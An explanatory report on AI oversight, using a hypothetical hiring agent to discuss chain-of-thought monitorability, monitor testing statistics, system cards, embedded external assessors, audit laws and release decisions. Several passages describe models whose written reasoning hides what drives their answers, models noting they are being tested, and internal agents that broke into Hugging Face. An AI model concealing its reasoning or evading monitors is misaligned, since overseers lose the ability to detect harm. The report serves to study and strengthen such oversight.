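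OpenAI studied the effect of model size by training a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra reasoning the smaller model needs a "monitorability tax". The second company could accept this, since an applicant can easily wait another minute for a score. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

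Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. The model's new reasoning provided the monitor with more information than the reply alone. For the hiring agent, the company could limit follow-up questions to sessions that its first screen had flagged, which would add little to the cost.

### Results for the models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Across most lengths of reasoning, Astra's reasoning gave monitors less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could see both reasoning and actions also did worse, but monitors that could see only actions did better.

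OpenAI found that most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes none. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote longer reasoning, but it remained in two environments. In one of them, a health task, an opinion in the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to argue for the answer independently. This result is the most concerning for the second company, because a recruiter's remark or an applicant's age could affect a score in the same way.

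Some of the improvement in action monitoring was not real. In one environment, Sol's detection rate was lower only because long reasoning confused the monitor and it missed two cases.

The UK institute ran its own tests and found changes in three properties that affect monitoring:

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
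| Share of samples in which the model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning | 93% | 48% |
| Style of reasoning | More compressed, with more unclear phrases, but generally understandable | Less compressed |

The figure of 30.9 minutes may be too high if Astra's training data contained some of the problems. Testers measure the second property, controllability, by giving a model an instruction, such as to use only lowercase letters in its reasoning, and checking whether it complies. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out information a monitor needs. OpenAI's own test gave lower figures but a larger relative gap. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about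 Astra's overall monitorability.

Anthropic reported a milder change for Claude Mythos 5.1. When it repeated the controllability test on three sets of difficult questions, the model had more control over its reasoning than every earlier Claude model except Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence" that monitorability has declined. The caution is reasonable, because a model that follows an instruction about its reasoning won't necessarily conceal anything without being asked.

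For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, Google called monitoring "more challenging compared to past models", according to Davies and Bearman. It also described the model's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. After adjusting for reasoning length, Google found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This offers limited reassurance because, as Cheng points out, Gemini 3.1 Pro already had very strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

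### How worrying the decline is

OpenAI regards alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as intended, as the main protection against harm, and monitoring as an additional layer. In its tests, Astra respected safety and security limits more often than Sol did, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for releasing Astra even though it was harder to monitor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) likewise reports that models may be getting safer but harder to monitor.

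OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could disguise the reasoning it needs for a difficult task as unrelated text. OpenAI concludes that the danger of undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. For conspicuous harm, such as destroying data, it expects that a monitor that sees actions will be enough in many cases.

Critics doubt that the limit is so narrow. A task may require a model to reason without requiring it to write down the part of its reasoning that would reveal misbehavior. The hiring agent could compare an applicant's experience with a vacancy in detail and never mention that it lowered her score because of her age. These critics think OpenAI should already have less confidence in its monitors, while OpenAI says it would lose confidence if later models continued the trend.

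They also object that part of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour depends on reading its reasoning, which has become less informative. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Partly for that reason, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

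The two sides also disagree about the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. Controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. It rose along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. If greater ability is the cause, each stronger model will probably be harder to monitor, and the developer will have no simple mistake to correct.

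Some safety experts suspect that Astra's design is responsible. According to a report in *Fortune* cited by Davies and Bearman, Astra uses a "looped transformer", which lets a model do more reasoning internally before writing. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. It says it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but that statement does not explicitly cover the rise in what Astra can do without written reasoning. Outsiders can't determine whether the design is responsible without details of the architecture.

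OpenAI's case is persuasive for obvious harm, because its monitors still have access to the model's actions. The critics have the better argument about subtle harm, which is most of what can go wrong in hiring. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not said what that limit is.

### What the developers disclose

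Davies and Bearman used their five indicators to assess what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three developers received full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. Marks were partial when, for example, a developer had tested only one subject or had published the result in a research paper instead of a system card.

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible. They are probably right, but for four of the five indicators their audit shows only that developers can report them in part. Buyers also can't compare the three developers, because they define legibility and faithfulness differently and use different tasks. The proposal would only partly fix this, because it specifies what developers should report but lets them choose the tests. This makes it harder to train a model for one known test, but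 it also lets each developer pick a test on which its model does well.

The published figures give the second company, at best, a reason to prefer one model over another. None of them comes from screening CVs, so the company has to run its own test.

### How many cases a pass mark needs

Suppose the second company will release the agent on a new model only if its monitor catches at least 95% of harmful sessions. It plants 59 harmful sessions, and the monitor catches them all. A monitor with a true detection rate of exactly 95% would catch all 59 with probability 0.95^59 ≈ 0.049, just under 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%. To say with the same confidence that the rate is above 99%, it would need the monitor to catch all of 299 planted sessions, since 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495.

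If the company allows some misses, it needs more cases for the same confidence:

| Misses allowed | Cases for a rate above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The larger tests are less likely to reject a good monitor. A monitor with a true detection rate of 99% would pass the shortest test, which requires it to catch all 59 cases, only about 55% of the time. It would pass the test with 124 cases and two allowed misses about 87% of the time.

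A detection rate measured on only a few positive cases is very uncertain. OpenAI leaves out results from its outcome-property evaluations that have fewer than three positive cases, which is a low minimum for a single result. Catching three out of three cases shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 37%.

The company must set the number of cases and allowed misses before it starts testing. If it keeps adjusting the monitor and retesting it on 59 new cases, a monitor that never catches more than 95% of cases has almost a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the adjustments may improve the monitor only on those cases.

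All these figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of the harm that will occur in use, but planted cases almost never are. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of hidden instructions in CVs and 60% of unexplained low scores for older applicants, and each makes up half of the real harm. Its true detection rate is then about 80%. If all 59 test cases contain hidden instructions, the monitor has a better than even chance of passing. The company would then announce a detection rate above 95%, and testing more cases of the same kind would make the company more confident in that wrong figure.

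The company can reduce this error by setting a pass mark for each kind of harm. With four kinds and a mark of 95% for each, it would need 59 cases of each kind, or 236 in total, with no misses. The cases have to differ, since 59 versions of one CV are closer to one case than to 59 separate ones.

Real incidents make the most realistic tests, but if the company collects only sessions that its monitor flagged on the old model, it leaves out everything the monitor missed, and the detection rate will look too high. It should add cases from applicants' complaints and audits of past decisions, as well as test sessions written by people who haven't seen the monitor's instructions.

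## Judging the published documentation and having it checked

The second company can plant harmful sessions to test its own monitor, but it can't repeat most of the tests the developer ran on the model. It depends on the developer's system card or transparency report for those results, as regulators and the public often do. A careful reader can tell from these documents how much the developer has actually committed to, but checking whether the contents are true usually takes an independent assessor with access to the company.

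### Five questions for each item

An assessor starts with a list of what the document should contain, such as the items SB 53 requires, and asks the same five questions about each item. The answers below are invented examples about monitoring.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item there? | A link to a general safety policy | A passage on monitoring, or a reason for leaving it out |
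| Is it specific? | "We use robust monitoring" | Which traffic the monitor reads, what it looks for and who responds |
| Does it describe the released version? | "Tests on a recent version" | A version number and a test date |
| Does it give a method and numbers? | "The monitor performed well" | "It flagged 122 of 124 planted sessions", with an account of who planted them |
| Can an outsider check it? | "Internal tests confirmed this" | Published test cases, or a named assessor's own report |

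The version matters because developers often test a model before they finish training it, and the results may no longer hold for the released model. OpenAI, for example, writes in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, since GPT-4. The second company can compare the version in the card with the one in its own log if the developer uses the same names in both.

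Test scores need a further check, because a model may have seen the questions during training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

The assessor should record a missing item as unknown, because readers can easily mistake a blank for "no problem found". A missing item doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and the developer may have a lawful reason to redact it.

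### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does well on the first two questions. It reports the decline in monitorability, although that reflects badly on OpenAI's product, and it separates the part of the decline that comes from shorter reasoning from the rest. The second company can use that detail by choosing a setting that makes the model reason for longer.

Outsiders can also examine the method behind the results, since OpenAI had described its test environments nine months earlier. OpenAI reports how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning together with the length of that reasoning, which is needed to compare two models fairly.

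OpenAI added one of its most important caveats six days after the release. An assessor should therefore keep a dated copy of the documentation and check for changes before relying on it.

Two outside organisations tested Astra, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not finish its tests and Apollo Research considered its own results inconclusive. A checklist that recorded only whether external evaluation took place would therefore be misleading. An assessor also has to read what the evaluators concluded.

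OpenAI's assurances about the future are the weakest part because no test result could contradict them. OpenAI promises to respect a limit on further decline but doesn't disclose the limit, and it expects that monitoring actions will be enough in many cases but doesn't specify which.

### Rewriting a vague claim

OpenAI has itself published a good definition of the missing safety claims. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that is relevant to its safety and can be tested with evidence. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside assessments around such claims, with the assessor trying to verify or falsify each one.

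Published documentation often contains little that anyone could prove wrong. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire on how organisations manage AI risk, one company lists the "frequency of flagged outputs" among the measures it uses. Its answer doesn't give the frequency or name a product or period. Even a figure would be ambiguous, because fewer flags can mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor misses more.

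The second company could write this instead:

> In January 2028, monitor 5 read all 1,240,000 sessions that agent 3.2 ran on model large-2027-11-20 and flagged 12,524 of them. On 15 January it also flagged 122 of 124 planted sessions in which a CV contained hidden instructions. Our auditor wrote the planted sessions and keeps them. We have not tested whether the monitor detects unexplained low scores.

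Employers can add up their own session counts and compare the total with the first figure. The planted sessions support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the monitor detects more than 95% of hidden instructions. The auditor can test this claim again with 124 new planted sessions. If the monitor's detection rate is at least 95%, the chance that it misses 15 or more of them is below 1%, so missing that many would refute the claim.

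A marketing department would delete the last sentence of the rewritten claim, but that sentence is the most useful one to an employer worried about age discrimination, who now knows to ask for another test. Few companies will volunteer a statement this exact while their competitors can just claim "robust monitoring", so an employer may have to ask for one in the purchase contract.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

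A reader can't tell from one card whether its developer discloses more than other developers do. Wan and colleagues compare developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each to submit a report on its practices. Six of the scored companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, did not prepare a report, so the researchers collected the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, but a person reviewed everything they found. The researchers then scored each indicator and gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

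The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index, shows how OpenAI answered a question about web crawling. The company named its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how website owners can keep it out. An answer earns the point by giving these two details, whether or not the crawler takes too much.

The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

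The average in 2024 was 58, and Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a decline in transparency. The scores only partly support that conclusion, because they also replaced many of the indicators and added companies. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A new group of seven indicators covers monitoring after deployment. They ask whether the developer has disclosed or set up:

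- a public bug bounty that covers the model;
- a process for outsiders to report flaws;
- a policy on legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith;
- major security incidents involving the model;
- incidents of misuse;
- coordination with government bodies on evaluation;
- a way for users to send feedback, with a summary of what they report.

These seven points are sensible, but they mostly concern how the developer and the public learn about problems. None of them measures what share of traffic a monitor reads or how much harm it catches. A developer could earn all seven with a web page, a feedback form and a few honest incident notices, even if its monitor missed nearly all the harm.

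The index measures disclosure, so its total can mislead a buyer who treats it as a safety rating. Disclosing how much water training used counts as much as disclosing evidence that the safeguards work. A developer would gain points for publishing alarming test results in full. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the total partly reflects how much effort a company put into reporting.

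For the second company, a few individual indicators are more useful than the total score. It should check whether the developer discloses a versioning protocol, a change log, a policy on keeping and deleting data, and the outside parties who evaluated the model's risks. It should look up the current disclosures, because the researchers finalised all the scores before October 2025, some months before SB 53 took effect.

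### What access an assessor needs

Wan and colleagues also found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. One remedy is to let outsiders run their own tests. OpenAI had outside teams test GPT-5 for autonomy, deception and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, among other things. Such teams usually access the model through an interface shortly before release.

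Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model through an interface is too late and too narrow. The Hugging Face incident arose well before there was a final version to test. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers cannot discover those risks by prompting the model through an interface.

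The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these evaluators need to use the monitoring systems and internal models, interview staff, and read documents such as agent logs and incident reports. The paper also recommends that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the developer give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request.

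There is some evidence that on-site assessment by outsiders works. In March 2026, a staff member of the non-profit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A later visit to OpenAI suggests that being on site is not enough if assessors can't reach the evidence. METR and Redwood Research spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

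Developers have reasons to be wary of evaluators, who may see trade secrets by accident or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and who take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage this by vetting and supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away and imposing a waiting period before they join a competitor. They point out that nuclear plants, banks and food producers already undergo onsite inspections. But many of those inspectors have a statutory right of entry, whereas AI developers invite their evaluators and can stop doing so.

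### Who may publish, and when

A developer that can veto an evaluator's findings will probably end up with a favourable report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report in advance and could redact sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it disliked it. The evaluator would disclose whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

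METR followed a more cautious procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the public report included only the non-public facts that the company had approved. This probably led companies to share more than they otherwise would have, but readers can't know which facts a company held back.

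METR also chose not to tie its report to any release. This works well for assessing risks from models that companies use internally, which may exist for months before the public hears of them. It is less helpful to the second company, which wants to know whether the model it will switch to next week is safe to use, because a report published after the switch can only inform later ones.

OpenAI's principles for assessors, as Constantin describes them, would give developers time to fix problems before publication. This is normal practice for security holes, since publishing them at once would help attackers. It makes less sense for behavioural flaws that have no quick fix, because customers would keep using the model without knowing about them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* applies the norms of cybersecurity, with advance notice to the developer, to clearly defined vulnerabilities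 that have a feasible technical fix. It places most problems with model behaviour in a separate category.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' own announcements with the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) blog post on the programme, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

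| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The model's internal activity during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
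| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; by preliminary agreement, also its monitors | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, on released models only |

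Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

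The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce found that another internal model deceived its users, it could tell the committee, but the public would have to rely on OpenAI to disclose it.

Apollo's terms include an unusual rule that it can publish what it hears in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the pilot. The right is valuable,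 but a reader would still not learn that the monitor had been off.

### The argument over employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers quoted by the American broadcaster NPR say the programme falls well short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that access to employees matters because employees tell assessors what the assessors have missed.

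Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company now wants to withdraw it quietly. His work at OpenAI gave him inside knowledge, but he may also have a grievance, because the company has since fired him and two other safety employees.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

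The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. The pilots still have value, because training records, monitoring records and raw reasoning are much better evidence than answers from an interface. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme partly because OpenAI started it voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

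The four arrangements are also not equally independent. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. That may well make the models safer, but a buyer judging whether OpenAI's published claims are true should give more weight to Apollo's or METR's conclusions.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have promised

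Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar promise before Altman did, and described it as a unilateral commitment to an ongoing arrangement. The company has let an outsider attack its monitors at least once, in METR's three-week test. NPR also mentions that a later outside report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research alarmed some people in the field. That report suggests that outside assessors can publish findings that are awkward for the company they examine.

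The companies' written policies are looser than their executives' speeches. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as providing for external evaluations "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's framework commits it to working with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer that invited no outside evaluators could still claim to have followed such a policy. The EU's Code of Practice is firmer, because it generally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk.

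A checkable version would name the assessor, the systems it may examine, the date of its report and who can delay publication. The terms of the OpenAI pilots come closer to this than any of the three policies do.

### Audit duties in state law

Illinois is the only state so far to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The law also regulates the auditor's access and how the results are kept and published, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an October 2026 summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. But the audit will be only as strict as the framework, so an auditor will have little to check if a developer promises only "appropriate" testing.

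California and Virginia are working on how to regulate AI auditors, but neither state yet requires anyone to hire one. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, so legislators may have a bill to consider in early 2027. Under these laws, a developer can therefore release models throughout 2027 without an audit.

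Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on a client's figures. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The case supports the group's point that a bad audit can destroy an auditor, but it also shows that this risk did not prevent the bad audit. Under the Illinois law the developer chooses its own auditor, as Enron did, so California's standards and register could matter as much as the duty to have an audit.

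### An assurance procedure for a product

These programmes will not examine the hiring agent, because the embedded assessors study OpenAI's models and the Illinois audit applies to large frontier developers. The second company needs a procedure for checking a particular product and the organisation around it, such as the one Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*.

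They distinguish assurance from an audit. In their usage, an audit mostly examines results after deployment and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, takes place at several points in its life and ends with recommendations. Their procedure has four components:

- a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring it in use;
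- interview questions for each role, including leaders, developers, end users and the people the system affects;
- a rubric that rates both the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading;
- a template for the final report.

The assessor identifies the people in each role, interviews them, and collects data, code and documents. The ratings then determine which of four overall grades the system receives. It gets the lowest grade if the assessor did not get enough access to judge, the next if it falls short of baseline expectations, the third if it meets them without evidence of best practice, and the highest if it follows best practice.

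Making inadequate access a separate grade is a good idea, because otherwise a company could refuse to show its logs and still advertise that an independent assessor had "reviewed" its product.

The researchers tried the procedure on two real systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, and seven people at a public agency about a system that helped it allocate housing assistance. Each interview lasted one to two hours, so even the larger case took at most 14 hours of interviewing. The researchers also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion.

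Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the procedure is sound, usable in different organisations and able to identify problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that timing matters. The firm had shut down its tagging tool before the assessment, so any advice on improving it came too late, while the housing system was still in testing.

The evidence is thin, which the researchers acknowledge by calling it exploratory. They developed the rubric partly from interviews about the tagging tool and then applied it to the same tool, which made the test easy to pass. The experts gave their views after a ten-minute presentation and had not used the procedure. The interviews in the housing case included no one who needed housing, although the procedure provides for including the people a system affects, who for the hiring agent would be job applicants.

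Still, the procedure would uncover things that a system card for the model can't. An assessor could ask the recruiters how often they overrule a score, find out from the engineers who receives an alarm at night, and discover that the two groups disagree about who can stop the agent. The second company should arrange the first round while the agent is still in testing, when it can change the design without having to reconsider thousands of rejected applicants.

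## Deciding whether the conditions for release are met

The second company can now log its agent, test its monitor and judge the developer's system card, but it still has to decide whether the results justify release. For each condition, it has to settle what counts as evidence, what result is good enough, who signs off and what happens if the result falls short. It should write this down before testing, because if the pass mark is 95% and the monitor scores 93% while customers are waiting, the company will be tempted to lower the mark.

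### A decision table for the hiring agent

This invented table is from March 2028, when the company wants to release agent 3.3 on a newer model.

| Condition | Evidence | Pass mark | Result | Who signs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs can reconstruct a session | 200 marked test applications | All ten steps under one trace number, every time | 200 of 200 | Head of engineering | No release |
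| Monitor detects hidden instructions in CVs | 124 sessions planted by the auditor | At most 2 missed | 1 missed | Head of monitoring | Repair, then retest on new cases |
| Monitor detects unexplained low scores for older applicants | 124 sessions planted by the auditor | At most 2 missed | 23 missed (failed) | Head of monitoring | Chief executive chooses a remedy |
| People can read every alarm | One week of replayed sessions | At most 20 a day after the second stage | 13 a day | Head of operations | Add reviewers or improve the second stage |
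| Documents describe this version | Technical file, instructions for use, developer's card | Every required item, with matching version numbers | Complete | Compliance officer | No release |
| Somebody can stop the agent | Unannounced test alarm at 3 a.m. | Stopped within 15 minutes | 9 minutes | Head of operations | No release |

The people who sign vouch for the evidence, so none of them should be the manager whose launch date is at risk. The rows on logs and documents implement duties under the AI Act, which nobody in the company can waive. The company itself chose the 95% detection rate behind the two monitor tests and may depart from it if it does so openly, although equality law still applies to every score.

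The company also needs a rule on retests, because even a monitor that catches 99% of cases fails a 124-case test about 13% of the time. If the company tested for four kinds of harm this way, that monitor would pass all four tests only about 57% of the time. Allowing one retest for each kind, on fresh cases, raises that to about 93%. But it also raises the chance that a monitor that catches only 95% of cases will pass for any one kind of harm, from just under 5% to almost 10%.

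But bad luck can't explain the failed item. A monitor with a true detection rate of 95% would miss about six of 124 cases and would almost never miss as many as 23.

### What to do about the failed item

Suppose an audit of test decisions suggests that the new agent would give low scores to 20 older applicants a day without good reason. The monitor would miss almost four of them at its measured detection rate of 81%, compared with one at a rate of 95%.

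Delaying the release would let the company keep running the old version while engineers improve the monitor, but the old version may be worse, since the company had never before tested its monitor for unexplained low scores. The company should run an equivalent test on the old version before assuming that waiting is safer. It also needs to know how long the developer will keep the old model available.

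Restricting who can use a model limits the number of people affected. If the company released the new agent only to a few employers with 2,000 sessions a day, the monitor would miss a biased score about once every five days. But each applicant to those employers would still face the same risk. A restricted release makes the most sense when the first users can see failures and report them. For example, OpenAI's staff were the first users of its long-running model and saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed.

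Removing tools works well when the harm comes from an action. Without the tool that sends rejection emails, the agent can't reject anyone by mistake. A biased score would still reach the recruiter, so the company would have to remove the score and let the agent only summarise CVs. Many employers would then no longer want to pay for the agent.

Human review can take too much staff time if the company applies it broadly. If 8,000 applicants a day are over 50 and a third of them get low scores, reading those sessions at five minutes each would take about 225 hours a day. The company could instead have the agent rescore those applications with the age clues removed, which would add about 7% to its sessions. If the score changed noticeably in 3% of cases, people would have about 80 sessions to read, which would take less than seven hours.

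The last option is to release with a recorded exception. The chief executive signs a statement that gives the failed result, the reason for going ahead, any extra safeguards and an expiry date. It should also give the expected harm. Over 60 days, the monitor would miss about 220 biased scores, compared with 60 if it met its pass mark. A chief executive who has to sign next to that number may well decide to wait. Quietly lowering the pass mark to 80% would affect applicants in the same way but leave no record of the decision.

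The second scoring run with human review is the best remedy for this failure because it addresses the bias directly. The company should hold the release until it has tested the monitor and the second run together on 124 new cases. If together they miss no more than two, the agent meets the original condition and needs no exception.

### The argument that connects the results

An agent can meet every condition in a table and still be unsafe, because the table doesn't show why those conditions are enough. A safety case is meant to supply that reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Other safety-critical industries already use them.

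A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into parts that evidence can support or refute. The second company might claim that no more than one biased score a day will go unnoticed. This depends on three things:

- the agent produces at most 20 such scores a day, according to the audit;
- the monitor catches at least 95% of them, according to the planted sessions;
- a reviewer corrects each flagged score before a recruiter relies on it, according to the times in the log.

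If the agent produces 20 biased scores a day and the monitor misses 5% of them, one goes unnoticed (20 × 0.05 = 1). If the audit was wrong and the agent produces 100 a day, five go unnoticed, even though the monitor performs exactly as tested. Writing out the argument exposes a gap in the decision table, which has no row for the number of biased scores. The company can also use the argument to decide what to monitor after release, since a rise in biased scores would undermine the safety case. Because the people who write a safety case usually want the release to go ahead, somebody else should have the job of looking for flaws in it.

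OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before release, as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It is still working on a framework to codify the practices, so the guidelines are best read as a statement of intent.

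### What developers require of themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

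OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53 and to summarize the framework it must have under the EU's Code of Practice. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents why, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. It treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

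The two documents and the company's posts differ in how firmly they bind OpenAI to monitor anything.

| Rule | Where OpenAI states it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor all training by reinforcement and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Posts from August 2026 | Company rule, which OpenAI can change |
| Run an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models | Astra safety overview | Company rule |
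| Monitor all external use of Astra that involves tools | Astra safety overview | Company rule |
| Use monitoring after release to identify whether a model needs more safeguards | Frontier Governance Framework | Enforceable through SB 53, but with no detection rate |
| Do not deploy a model above the acceptable level of risk | Frontier Governance Framework | Enforceable through SB 53, but OpenAI judges the level |

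The most specific monitoring rules are therefore the easiest to withdraw. The legal framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

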